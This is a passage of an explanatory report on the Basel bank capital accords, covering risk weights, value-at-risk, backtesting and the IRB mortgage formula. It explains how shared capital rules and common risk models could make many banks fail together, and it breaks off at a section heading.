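# The Basel bank capital rules and the risk that shared risk models fail together

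## What a bank's capital is and what the Basel accords required

The Basel accords are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before they reach depositors and lenders. Supervisors from twelve countries agreed on the first accord, Basel I, in 1988. It fixed a percentage, the risk weight, for each class of asset. Basel II, which followed in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of risk in a common formula. More than a hundred countries adopted the first accord, so by the financial crisis of 2007–09 banks on several continents measured their safety in much the same way.

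Critics argue that shared rules made the crisis worse by pushing banks into the same assets, the same reactions to falling prices and the same mistakes, and that the rules then took decades to correct. The argument has drawn new interest now that governments and developers are discussing common risk thresholds and test methods for artificial intelligence, which would also apply the same measure to many firms.

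### Capital on a small balance sheet

Take a bank with $100 million of assets. Depositors and other lenders supplied $94 million of the money and shareholders supplied the remaining $6 million, which is the bank's capital.

| Assets | $ million | Funding | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to businesses | 60 | Deposits and borrowing | 94 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | Capital | 6 |
| US Treasury notes (government debt) | 10 | | |
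| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The $6 million is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes. It isn't cash in a vault, because the bank has lent it out with the rest of its money. Suppose business borrowers default and $3 million of loans become worthless. The bank's assets fall to $97 million, but it still owes $94 million, because it must repay depositors in full even when borrowers don't repay their loans. The whole loss therefore reduces capital, which falls by half to $3 million. Another loss of more than $3 million would leave the bank owing more than it owns.

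Shareholders nonetheless prefer a bank to hold little capital. Cornford (2008), in *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril*, explains that capital costs more than deposits because those who provide it usually expect a higher return. Suppose the bank's assets earn $5 million a year after running costs and it pays 4% on what it borrows. With $6 million of capital, it pays $3.76 million in interest, and the remaining $1.24 million is a 21% return on the shareholders' money. With $10 million of capital, profit rises to $1.4 million but the return falls to 14%. Holding less capital therefore gives shareholders a higher return in a good year, but it also means that losses wipe them out sooner in a bad one. Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, describes capital as money that a bank cannot lend at a profit. This is a common mistake, since a bank can lend its shareholders' money as freely as its depositors'.

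Lenders to an ordinary company would demand higher interest as its capital fell, but bank depositors with a government guarantee have little reason to do so. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, bases the case for a legal minimum on the harm bank failures do to outsiders, since taxpayers pay for rescues and the wider economy suffers when trouble spreads through the financial system.

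### How the common rule came about

In June 1974, West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small Cologne bank. Herstatt had received payment on a number of currency trades but had not yet made its own payments, so banks around the world took losses. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, created what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. According to the committee's own history, its early work was about closing gaps in supervision. It turned to capital later, when the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s showed how thin the capital of the main international banks had become.

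The Basel Committee decides by consensus and says it has no formal supranational authority, though it expects its members to implement its standards fully and on time. A standard binds a bank only once the bank's own country has enacted it. The United States did this in 1989, when four federal agencies issued their own versions of Basel I, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. Countries were free to set higher minimums, and some details were left to national discretion from the start.

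The pressure for a single capital ratio came from Washington. After Mexico's default, Levinson recounts, members of Congress wanted US banks to hold more capital, and the bankers objected that this would hand business to foreign rivals. They most feared Japanese banks, which were then the world's largest and could lend cheaply because regulators in Tokyo let them operate with little capital. In 1983 Congress compromised by telling the Reagan administration to seek a common international standard. Talks in Basel stalled because no country wanted to raise costs for its own banks. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England then struck their own deal, which Levinson dates to 1986, and published it early in 1987. Japan joined because it feared a plan shaped only by London and Washington, and the rest of the Committee followed with a somewhat weaker version.

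The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) opens with two aims: to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce competitive inequality between banks of different countries. Only the second requires the same rule everywhere, because a country can strengthen its own banks alone but cannot stop foreign rivals from undercutting them. The drafters therefore wanted uniformity for its own sake, and critics later attacked this uniformity.

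### Basel I and its risk weights

Under Basel I a bank multiplied each asset by its risk weight and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital had to equal at least 8% of that sum by the end of 1992.

| Risk weight | Main assets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; debts of OECD governments |
| 20% | Claims on banks in OECD countries; claims of up to one year on other banks |
| 50% | Loans fully secured by a mortgage on a home |
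| 100% | Loans to businesses; most foreign-currency debts of non-OECD governments; longer claims on non-OECD banks; property |

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries. A fifth weight, 10%, was available to national supervisors for certain public-sector claims.

The small bank above has risk-weighted assets of $75 million: $60 million for the business loans, $15 million for the mortgages and nothing for the Treasury notes. Its $6 million of capital is exactly 8% of that, so it just complies. After the $3 million loss, it has $3 million of capital against $72 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 4.2%. To get back to 8%, it can raise $2.76 million from shareholders, who may be reluctant after such a loss, or it can shrink, for instance by selling $34.5 million of business loans and using the proceeds to pay off debt.

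At least half of the required capital had to be shareholders' money and disclosed reserves. The rest could take weaker forms, such as long-term debt that ranks behind deposits. Levinson points out that most governments protected the holders of these bond-like instruments when they rescued banks in the crisis. A good part of the 8% therefore absorbed no losses.

The Committee admitted that its weights rested on "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks against using them to price loans. It gave home mortgages half the weight of business loans because mortgage losses had been very low in most countries, and it told supervisors to apply the lower weight under strict criteria. Politics also influenced the choice. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, cites earlier work on influential members who wanted to protect mortgage lending at home. She accepts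 that the lower weight made economic sense in the 1980s, when mortgages went to borrowers with good credit. The weight stayed the same in the 2000s, although it made much less sense for subprime mortgages, which went to people with poor credit and small deposits.

The rules also required capital for promises to lend, after converting them into an equivalent amount of lending. Commitments of more than one year counted at half their face value, and those of up to one year counted at zero. The zero rate became important for asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt that a separate vehicle issues to buy long-term assets, with a bank's guarantee. Romano notes that the paper itself required no capital from the bank, and that the guarantee required less than a fifth of the capital the same loans would have needed on the bank's own balance sheet.

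The Committee could have used a simpler measure, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no risk weights. The small bank's leverage ratio is 6% before the loss. The Committee preferred risk weights because a leverage ratio captures off-balance-sheet promises poorly, makes for unfair comparisons between differently structured banking systems and discourages banks from holding safe, liquid assets. The last objection is serious, because a risky loan looks more attractive than a Treasury note if both need equal capital. Romano argues the opposite case, that a leverage ratio does not favour one asset over another and so gives banks in different countries no common reason to crowd into the same one. US regulators kept a leverage ratio alongside the Basel requirement throughout.

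### Securitisation, ratings and the $1,000 example

Securitisation turns a pool of loans into securities that investors can buy. A sponsor might gather $100 million of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in three slices, or tranches: a first-loss tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If the mortgages lose $8 million, the first-loss tranche loses its full $5 million and the middle tranche loses $3 million. The senior holders lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. A senior tranche is safer than the pool behind it, so there is a sound argument for requiring less capital against it, unless losses are likely to exceed what the lower tranches can absorb.

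Most buyers judged that likelihood by a credit rating, which is a private agency's opinion of how likely a debtor is to pay. The top grade is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB, and everything from BBB up counts as investment grade. The issuer normally pays the agency. Romano writes that pools of subprime mortgages yielded senior tranches with the same investment-grade ratings as pools of sound mortgages because both had the same structure of loss-absorbing layers.

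With those two pieces in place, the effect of the weights is easy to see. The example is Romano's:

| $1,000 placed in | Risk weight | Capital at 8% | Where the weight came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business loan | 100% | $80 | Basel I |
| A home mortgage | 50% | $40 | Basel I |
| A highly rated mortgage security | 20% | $16 | US rule of 2001; Basel II |
| A US Treasury note | 0% | $0 | Basel I |

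The $40 of capital behind one $1,000 mortgage could instead support $2,500 of highly rated mortgage securities.

The $16 comes from a US rule that four agencies published in the Federal Register on 29 November 2001 as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), and that took effect on 1 January 2002. Romano attributes the figure to the Basel accords in the main text and mentions the separate US rule only in a footnote, but the 1988 Basel text has no weight for rated securities. The US rule gave tranches rated AAA or AA a weight of 20%, those rated A 50%, BBB 100% and BB 200%. Romano's phrase "investment grade" is therefore too broad, since a BBB tranche needed as much capital as a business loan. Until then, US banks could weight ordinary mortgage-backed securities at 50%, like the mortgages behind them. For the best privately issued tranches,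 the rule cut the requirement from $40 to $16 per $1,000. It was stricter for the lowest tranches, where banks now had to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of most unrated first-loss pieces they kept.

Several firms and trade bodies warned regulators about relying on ratings, citing the conflict of interest when the bank that wants a good rating also pays for it. Regulators replied that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the rating firms. Romano's account of the crisis, which follows the economist Gary Gorton, casts doubt on that reply. According to this account, lenders liked AAA collateral because it spared them from investigating. If Gorton is right, regulators were relying on investors for scrutiny that investors had left to the rating firms.

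So for US banks, the strongest incentive in the example came from a national rule. The agencies had suggested using ratings in 1994, five years before the Committee's first outline of Basel II. Capital rules were only one reason for the growth of securitisation. Cornford reports that a working group of the Committee attributed a major part of the expansion in *non-mortgage* securitisation to banks avoiding capital charges. Large-scale securitisation of mortgages began before Basel I, and he thinks much of it would have happened anyway.

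### The 1996 amendment and Basel II

Basel I covered the risk that borrowers fail to pay. In January 1996 the Committee added a requirement for market risk, the risk that a bank loses money when the prices of the securities and currencies it trades change. The requirement was to take effect at the end of 1997. For the first time a bank could calculate part of its requirement with an internal model, its own statistical estimate of risk, if its supervisor approved. The usual measure was value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a set probability, such as 99%. Banks without an approved model used a standard method. From then on a bank could need quite different amounts of capital for the same mortgage security depending on whether it held the security as a long-term investment or in its trading book.

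Basel II, which the Committee released in June 2004, extended the use of banks' own estimates to lending. The 8% minimum stayed. What changed was the calculation of risk-weighted assets, and banks had two broad ways to do it:

- In the standardised approach, weights depended largely on outside credit ratings. A loan to a company rated AAA or AA needed 20% instead of 100%, and the weight on home mortgages fell from 50% to 35%, or $28 of capital per $1,000. Securitisation tranches in the top two rating grades took 20%, as in the US rule.
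- In the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks supplied estimates of default risk and a formula common to all countries turned them into required capital. The foundation version took only the probability of default from the bank. The advanced version also took its estimates of how much it would lose and how much the borrower would owe at that point.

Large banks had hoped that supervisors would accept the output of their complete credit-risk models, as the 1996 amendment had allowed for trading. The Committee refused. Cornford explains that this was partly because banks modelled credit risk in ways too different to compare, and partly because regulators distrusted how the models treated correlation, the tendency of loans to go bad together. Correlation can jump from low to very high in a crisis. The Committee addressed this distrust by writing the correlations into the common formula.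 Basel II also added a capital charge for operational failures such as fraud, and two further "pillars", supervisory review and public disclosure.

### Three channels of correlated failure

Ten copies of the small bank, in ten countries under the same rule, could fail together through *shared exposure*, which means that many firms hold the same assets or risks, so one shock hits them all. A low risk weight can cause this by making one kind of asset cheap for banks everywhere to hold. Romano emphasizes this danger most. She concedes that bank managers tend to herd even without a rule, because a manager who fails along with others escapes blame and governments are more likely to rescue many banks than one. But she argues that the risk weights steered them toward the same assets.

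*Shared reaction* means many firms respond to a shock in the same way at the same time, which makes the shock larger. One bank that must sell $34.5 million of loans to restore its ratio will probably find a buyer, but if ten banks must sell a total of $345 million in the same week, prices fall and cause new losses at all ten. Romano argues that VaR models had this effect in the crisis by leading banks with similar securities to sell them together.

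*Shared error* occurs when many firms rely on the same method or assumption and so all miss the same danger. Levinson is describing this when he complains that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. His example of Iceland fits the 1988 weights well. Because Iceland belonged to the OECD, a foreign bank needed only a fifth as much capital for a loan to an Icelandic bank as for the same loan to any multinational company. All three of Iceland's major banks failed.

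The channels often operate at the same time, but they require different evidence. Shared exposure can cause banks to fail even when they know exactly what they own. With shared error, banks' measurements agree, but the agreement is misleading. A shared reaction can start among banks whose portfolios and estimates were both reasonable a week earlier.

### Which rules applied in August 2007

Short-term funding markets seized up in August 2007. Judging whether a rule caused banks' troubles starts with checking whether it was in force by then.

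| Firms | Lending and long-term holdings | Trading positions | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial banks | Basel I weights, plus the US rule of 2001 on rated tranches | 1996 amendment; VaR models at large trading banks | Yes |
| US investment banks in the SEC's 2004 programme | Own models for credit risk on derivatives | Own models for market risk | None for the group |
| European banks | Mostly Basel I; some early users of Basel II | 1996 amendment, through EU law | Generally none |

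The investment banks in the middle row, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, were outside the Basel Committee's remit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, regulated them. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* set up a voluntary scheme that let certain firms compute their capital with mathematical models. Weber treats the scheme as an offshoot of the Basel approach, so this report covers these firms, but no international accord obliged them to join.

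Banks had hardly begun to use Basel II's credit models when the crisis started. The US agencies published their final version, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), on 7 December 2007, four months into the crisis. The Basel Committee's timetable made the foundation IRB approach available at the end of 2006 and the advanced one at the end of 2007. In the first year, the capital requirement for a bank on the foundation approach could not fall below 95% of what it would have been under the 1988 rules, so even an early adopter could reduce its required capital by only about 5% in 2007.

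The dates leave little room for the popular view that Basel II's lower requirements weakened European banks before August 2007. Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody, who partly blames those requirements and partly blames the lack of a leverage ratio like the American one. The dates don't count against that second explanation. Banks may have bought assets in 2006 because they expected lower risk weights, but that claim needs its own evidence.

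The dates when the rules took effect also make the $1,000 example harder to apply outside the United States. A European bank still on Basel I could not use a 20% weight for an AAA mortgage tranche unless its national regulator had allowed it. If such a bank held many of these tranches in 2007, the reason may be the VaR models for its trading book, the zero capital charge on short-term commitments to outside vehicles, or something other than capital rules.

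## The formulas in the rule texts and what they made the same for every bank

The rule texts for VaR models and the IRB formula show which numbers each bank could choose and which were the same for every bank. They can't show what banks did as a result, but any claim that the rules led banks to make the same errors or react the same way has to start from something the rules made the same for all of them.

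### Value-at-risk under the 1996 amendment

The Committee's first proposal for market risk, in April 1993, was a single standard method. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in 1995 the Committee proposed to let them, subject to conditions. *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) set out the final terms. Each day a bank had to calculate its VaR at the 99% level over ten trading days, using at least one year of past market data. Its capital requirement was then the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past sixty business days. The second figure is normally higher, because VaR rarely jumps to more than three times its recent average.

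The rules include a multiplier because a 99% limit alone gives less protection than it seems to. As GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* points out, a bank that held capital exactly equal to its ten-day VaR should expect to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once every four years. Many banks could have such losses at the same time if they traded alike. Banks complained that a factor of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basel Committee replied that extreme price moves happen more often than the normal distribution implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models handle exceptional events badly and often value options with shortcuts.

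Everything else was largely up to the bank. It could choose its own statistical method and use more than a year of past data. The final text also let it count correlations between, for example, share prices and interest rates if its supervisor thought the method sound. The 1995 proposal had ruled out counting such correlations, which usually lowers the total.

Banks in the United States had less choice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Bulletin 1996-49* that the federal agencies had issued a matching rule on 6 September 1996. According to the OCC's *Market Risk*, the rule required a national bank to use its own VaR model if its trading assets and liabilities exceeded $1 billion or made up at least 10% of its total assets.

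### What a calm year does to the figure

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of bonds in its trading book and assumes that daily price changes follow a normal distribution. Its loss should then exceed 2.33 standard deviations on only one day in a hundred. The bank multiplies that threshold by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to convert it from one day to ten.

| Standard deviation of daily price changes in the past year | One-day VaR | Ten-day VaR | Capital at three times VaR |
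|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (calm year) | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.4 million |
| 0.5% (rough year) | $1.2 million | $3.7 million | $11 million |

The bonds are the same in both rows, but after a calm year the bank needs less than half as much capital for them, whether or not the coming year will be calm.

Other banks get the same result because they all look back on the same year. Ten banks could hold different bonds and use different statistical methods, and each would still find few large losses in its data. The rule allowed a more cautious bank to use five years of data. If four of those years were calm and one was rough, the bank would need about $6.3 million in capital, over 40% more than its rivals for the same bonds. Banks therefore had a reason not to use the longer period.

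The Basel Committee acknowledged that a short observation period "could lead to a very low measure of risk" if markets had been unusually stable. But a long period makes the VaR figure slow to respond when markets change. The Committee had asked banks about using two observation periods and decided that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. It supported the one-year minimum with its own tests, which suggested that the minimum would reduce the differences between banks' VaR figures for the same positions. The Committee regarded those differences as a defect, but they offer some protection against banks failing together, because banks that measure the same position differently are less likely to all underestimate its risk.

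The low figures also rise once volatile days enter the data. The requirement on the $100 million of bonds then climbs towards $11 million at every bank that holds them. A bank that wants to keep to $4.4 million of capital must sell about $60 million of the bonds. Academic critics warned in 2001 that such sales would lead to more sales.

A year of prices contains even less information about securities that rarely change in price until they default. The Basel Committee noted that banks' models generally missed default risk and other sudden events affecting a single security. It therefore made banks hold at least half of the standard method's charge for issuer-specific risks, even if they claimed to model those risks. This precaution was sensible but insufficient. After the crisis, the Committee concluded that the framework based on the 1996 amendment "does not capture some key risks" and that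 this was a main contributor to trading-book losses.

### Counting the breaches

The amendment included a test for bad models. In its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the Committee told banks to look back over the past year, about 250 trading days, and count the days on which they had lost more than their one-day VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three such breaches.

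| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | Usually none |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Ask for more information; generally raise the multiplier, starting with an increase of 0.4 for five breaches |
| 10 or more | Red | Presume that the model is faulty |

The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more breaches. With a cut-off of seven breaches, a model that covers only 97% of days, and so understates a normally distributed loss by about a fifth, would pass 37.5% of the time. The Committee acknowledged this weakness but thought an imperfect test better than relying on supervisors' judgement alone.

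A calm year weakens the test further, because the bank then both builds and checks its model on calm data. In the example above, the bank's one-day VaR after a calm year is about $470,000. If the standard deviation then rises to 0.5%, losses will at first exceed that figure on about one day in six. Any bank with a similar model will soon reach the yellow or red zone, and its multiplier will rise along with its VaR. The test also covers only one bank at a time, so ten banks with four breaches each are all in the green zone, even if all ten breached on the same four days.

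The test spread beyond the Committee's members. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Key requirements* (October 2007) prescribed the same 250 days, 99% level and three colours, and defined the zones almost word for word as the Committee had in 1996.

### The IRB formula for a mortgage

For loans, Basel II took much more of the calculation out of banks' hands. In the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II on minimum capital, the formula for a home mortgage that is not in default is:

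K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R · G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

- K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan.
- PD, the probability of default, is the share of similar borrowers whom the bank expects to default in an average year.
- LGD, loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults, estimated for a downturn.
- R is the asset correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together.
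- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean zero and standard deviation one, is below x.
- G is the reverse of N. It turns a probability into the matching value of x, so G(0.999) is 3.09.

To get the risk weight, the bank multiplies K by 12.5, which is one divided by 8%.

The Committee explained the reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). It started from a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a borrower defaults if his assets are worth less than his debts at the end of the year. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a portfolio of loans by splitting each borrower's year into two parts:

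change in assets = √R · X + √(1 − R) · e

Here X is a factor shared by all borrowers, which the Basel Committee says can be read as the state of the global economy. The other term, e, is the borrower's own luck, such as an illness or a promotion. Both are standard normal variables. The borrower defaults if the total falls below G(PD), the threshold that makes the average default rate equal PD.

In a very large pool of small loans, borrowers' individual good and bad luck cancels out, and only X determines how many default. The formula sets X at −3.09, a value it should fall below only once in a thousand years. At that value, a borrower defaults if his own luck e is below (G(PD) + √R · 3.09) / √(1 − R). N gives the probability of that, which is the default rate in such a bad year. Subtracting PD removes the average losses, which the bank should cover from interest income and provisions, and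 multiplying by LGD turns defaults into losses.

For a mortgage with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 25% and the prescribed R of 0.15, G(0.01) is −2.33 and √0.15 is 0.387. The numerator is therefore −2.33 + 0.387 × 3.09, or about −1.13. Dividing by √0.85, which is 0.922, gives −1.23, and N(−1.23) is 11%, so 11% of such borrowers default in the terrible year instead of 1%. The first column of figures below shows the calculation for this loan through to its capital requirement, and the other two columns each change one input.

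| | First loan | PD halved | R doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| LGD | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| R | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Default rate in the terrible year | 11.0% | 6.7% | 22.4% |
| K | 2.5% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Risk weight | 31% | 19% | 67% |
| Capital per $1,000 | $25 | $16 | $54 |

The Federal Reserve's *Illustrative IRB risk weights* gives 34.46% and 21.05% for the first two loans. Those figures come from an earlier draft of the rules, which still required banks to hold capital against average losses. Without that requirement, they fall to 31.3% and 19.5%, in line with the table.

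Under Basel I, each of these mortgages needed $40 of capital. A bank that could justify a PD of 0.5% instead of 1% reduced its requirement by another $9 per $1,000, so banks gained from optimistic estimates. But no bank could change the correlation, R, even though doubling it more than doubles the requirement.

If every borrower in the world depends on the same X, all banks with many small loans and exactly the required capital fail together, and only when X drops below −3.09. The 99.9% confidence level then means that no bank fails in most years and all of them fail about once in a thousand years, rather than that one bank in a thousand fails each year. This is not a forecast, because real banks usually hold more than the minimum and their borrowers live in different economies. But it shows that a very high confidence level for each bank does not protect against joint failure.

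### Who chose which number

| Input for a home mortgage | Who set it | Value or limits |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Bank | At least 0.03% |
| LGD | Bank | At least 10% during the first three years |
| Amount owed at default | Bank | Normally the outstanding balance |
| Asset correlation R | Committee | 0.15 |
| Confidence level | Committee | 99.9% |
| Form of the equation | Committee | One common factor, normal distributions |
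| Definition of default | Committee, with national options | 90 days overdue; up to 180 for retail loans |

Mortgages and other retail loans had no foundation approach, so every IRB bank supplied its own LGD for them. Under the foundation approach, the Committee set LGD at 45% for ordinary unsecured business loans. A formula also set the correlation for business loans, which fell from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, because weak firms more often fail for reasons specific to them.

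These choices were meant for a very large part of the world's banks. *Basel 2 at mid 2006* (2006) reports a 2004 survey of countries outside the Committee, in which 88 of 107 respondents intended to adopt Basel II. The Committee's own members brought the total to over a hundred. Many banks in these countries would have used the simpler standardised approach, but those that chose IRB would have applied a correlation of 0.15 to home loans in any country, however its housing market behaved.

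The formula has a single factor because the Basel Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan and not on what else the bank held. Only models with one common factor have this property. The Committee wanted it because most banks and supervisors could not have managed anything more complex. As a result, a bank with all its mortgages in one city needs no more capital per loan than a bank with mortgages across a continent. The Committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left concentrated portfolios to supervisory review. The formula also does not account for how many other banks hold similar loans, which is the main concern about shared exposure.

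The data might easily have pushed banks' estimates of PD and LGD the same way, even though each bank could make its own. The Basel Committee normally required five years of data, but during the transition national supervisors could accept two years at the start, rising by one each year. A bank that began at the end of 2006 might therefore have estimated its mortgage risk from two boom years. To guard against this, the rules required estimates to reflect long-run experience, LGD to allow for downturns, and banks with poor data to add a larger margin of caution. The 10% minimum for LGD existed because house-price cycles can be too long for short data series to capture. On the first loan above, it would have kept the risk weight from falling below about 13%.

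### Where the 15% correlation came from

Nobody can directly observe an asset correlation for homeowners, so the Basel Committee inferred it. The Committee collected data on how much capital large international banks thought they needed for their retail loans, along with the PD and LGD of each portfolio, and looked for the value of R that would make its formula produce roughly those amounts. It then repeated this with loss records from supervisors in the Group of Ten countries. The results did not match every bank, but the Committee was satisfied that "on average the figures work".

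If the big banks' models shared a bias, part of it went into the 15% that the Committee prescribed for every bank. The loss records were an independent check, but only on the kinds of bad years they contained. The 15% also reflects more than correlation, because the Committee didn't adjust separately for the long life of mortgages and included that effect in R instead.

The most detailed public support came from *The Asset-Correlation Parameter in Basel II for Mortgages on Single-Family Residences* (2003), by Calem and Follain, two economists at the Federal Reserve. They simulated losses on 30-year fixed-rate loans to US borrowers with good credit. They had no records of individual loans and adapted equations from a private company, Loan Performance Corporation, whose database covered 70–80% of US home-mortgage debt but left out pools of subprime loans. The company showed them summary statistics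 and described its methods in confidence.

The simulation ran 15,000 trials. Each trial started in a quarter between 1982 and 1991, spread the loans across metropolitan areas, and replayed the actual movements of interest rates and local house prices over the next ten years. The 15,000 trials were therefore variations on at most forty overlapping stretches of national history, one for each possible starting quarter. Those years included regional housing slumps, notably in New England and the Far West, but no nationwide fall in house prices like the one that began in 2006, so no trial could produce one.

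Calem and Follain then solved the Basel formula for the correlation that matched their simulated capital needs, and compared the answer with other models:

| Source | Implied correlation | Risk weight of the first loan above |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by an industry group, the Risk Management Association | 6–10% | 13–21% |
| Federal Reserve model | 12.2–16.1% | 26–34% |
| Basel II | 15% | 31% |
| Private mortgage insurers' data | Above 20% | Above 42% |

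A model from the rating agency Fitch gave results broadly similar to the Federal Reserve's. A model from an unnamed large financial institution produced a capital requirement about 50% higher than the Federal Reserve's. Calem and Follain concluded that 15% was reasonable for the prime fixed-rate loans they had studied. They said they had not examined adjustable-rate mortgages or home-equity loans, and had covered subprime loans only insofar as some borrowers in their data had low credit scores.

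Within those limits the conclusion is fair, and 15% was well above what the industry group wanted. The larger problem is that the Committee replaced a wide range of expert estimates with a single number. In 2003, experts' estimates of the capital needed for the same ordinary loan ranged from about $11 per $1,000 to more than $34. If each country had chosen its own number, some would have chosen worse ones, but they would not all have been wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

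The same study shows that data from good years could also lower the bank's own inputs to the formula. For "alt-A" loans, made to borrowers with slightly weaker credit or incomplete paperwork, Calem and Follain used loss rates from pools of loans made between 1993 and 1997. These rates implied a PD of 0.28% and a risk weight of 19%, compared with 50% under Basel I.

### Why the Committee wanted models and a common formula

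In *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), a consultation paper, the Committee gave two main reasons for moving beyond Basel I: capital should follow risk more closely, and banks should have an incentive to improve how they manage risk. It also wanted to keep competition between countries fair.

Calem and Follain's figures strongly support the first aim. In their model, a loan for 70% of a home's value to a borrower with an excellent credit score needed about $2 of capital per $1,000 lent. A loan for 95% of the value to a borrower with a poor score needed about $40. Basel I required $40 for both, which was about right for the second loan but twenty times what the first needed. This gave banks an incentive to prefer the second loan, which paid more interest for the same capital. A formula that requires more capital for the riskier loan removes that incentive if its estimates are sound.

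Basel II set risk-management conditions for the use of internal ratings. A bank had to show that it had used a broadly suitable rating system for three years, though supervisors could relax this requirement at first. The unit that designed and checked the ratings had to be independent of the staff who made the loans, and the bank had to compare its predictions with actual defaults.

The Committee fixed the correlation, R, itself to keep competition fair and make banks comparable. If each bank had chosen its own R, a bank could have cut the first loan's risk weight from 31% to 13% by assuming 6% instead of 15%, and supervisors would have had little evidence for objecting. The Committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates and in the model. Like the multiplier of three in the 1996 amendment, this gave every bank a cushion in proportion to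 its own calculated risk, so banks with more optimistic calculations got a smaller cushion.

The Committee encouraged banks to use whatever credit models suited them for their internal decisions, and said that its own choice of model did not mean it preferred that model to others. But it refused to accept PD and LGD estimates that a bank produced only for its supervisor, and required that internal ratings play an essential part in approving loans and allocating capital within the bank. A bank that believed mortgage correlations were 25% could use that figure in its own model and voluntarily hold extra capital, but its competitors needed to hold only the capital implied by a 15% correlation.

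## Theory and simulation of how shared rules can make banks fail together

A formula that suits one bank can do harm when hundreds of banks follow it, because their trades move the prices that the formula takes as given. Economists have mostly studied this problem with models and simulations, since banking crises are rare and differ too much to compare directly. A simulation can show that a shared rule could make banks fail together, and under which conditions, but not that this happened in 2007.

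### The warning of May 2001

Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) responded to the Basel Committee's request for comments on its Basel II proposals with *An Academic Response to Basel II*. They told the Committee that it had not considered how banks would react to the new rules, and wrote that value-at-risk (VaR) "can destabilise an economy and induce crashes when they would not otherwise occur".

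Daníelsson and colleagues argue that traders move prices by buying and selling, while a VaR model treats price movements like the weather, which a forecast can't change. In calm markets the difference hardly matters, because traders want different things and their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models respond to the same fall in prices by selling. Each sale lowers the price further, and no bank counts the harm that its own sale does to the others. Daníelsson and colleagues call this risk endogenous because the traders themselves produce it. Data from before the crisis then become useless for estimating risk, because traders behaved differently from one another at that time.

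Daníelsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, illustrate the point with London's Millennium Bridge, which wobbled so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close for over 18 months. The engineers had apparently assumed that the small sideways pushes from people's steps would cancel out across a crowd. But once the bridge moved, everyone on it shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which made it sway more. In later tests, the bridge moved only slightly with up to 156 people on it, but the wobble grew sharply when ten more were added.

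Their main financial example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programmes covered about $100 billion, or around 3% of the market's value. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October the market fell by about 10%. Under their strategies, investors should have responded by selling about $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday and crashed. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, after banks, hedge funds and companies that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close their positions at once.

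The two episodes are good evidence that identical selling can break a market, and 1987 suggests that selling by a small part of the market is enough. In both cases, though, traders adopted identical strategies without bank capital rules or any regulator requiring them to.

A few months before the academics, Persaud (2000), who ran research at State Street Bank, made a related argument in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*. He criticised the official remedy of the time, which was more market-sensitive risk management and more transparency. Investors already tend to herd. If they also obey risk limits that tighten as markets become volatile, a small rise in volatility can, according to Institutional Investor's *Mass in motion*, trigger alarms at a handful of banks with large positions. Those banks start to sell, and others with the same guidelines tend to react in the same way. In a later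 essay, Persaud criticised regulation that spreads the "best practice" of leading banks. He argued that regulation exists because even the best banks spend too little on the stability of the whole system, so copying them cannot fix the problem.

Banks' risk models can give very different estimates that still rise together. Daníelsson and colleagues report that in earlier tests by Daníelsson, common VaR methods gave estimates that could differ about fivefold. This seems to work against their argument, because banks with such different estimates would not all reach their limits on the same day. But when prices become more volatile, nearly all the models will give higher estimates, and banks that were close to their limits will have to sell.

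### One bank selling, and ten
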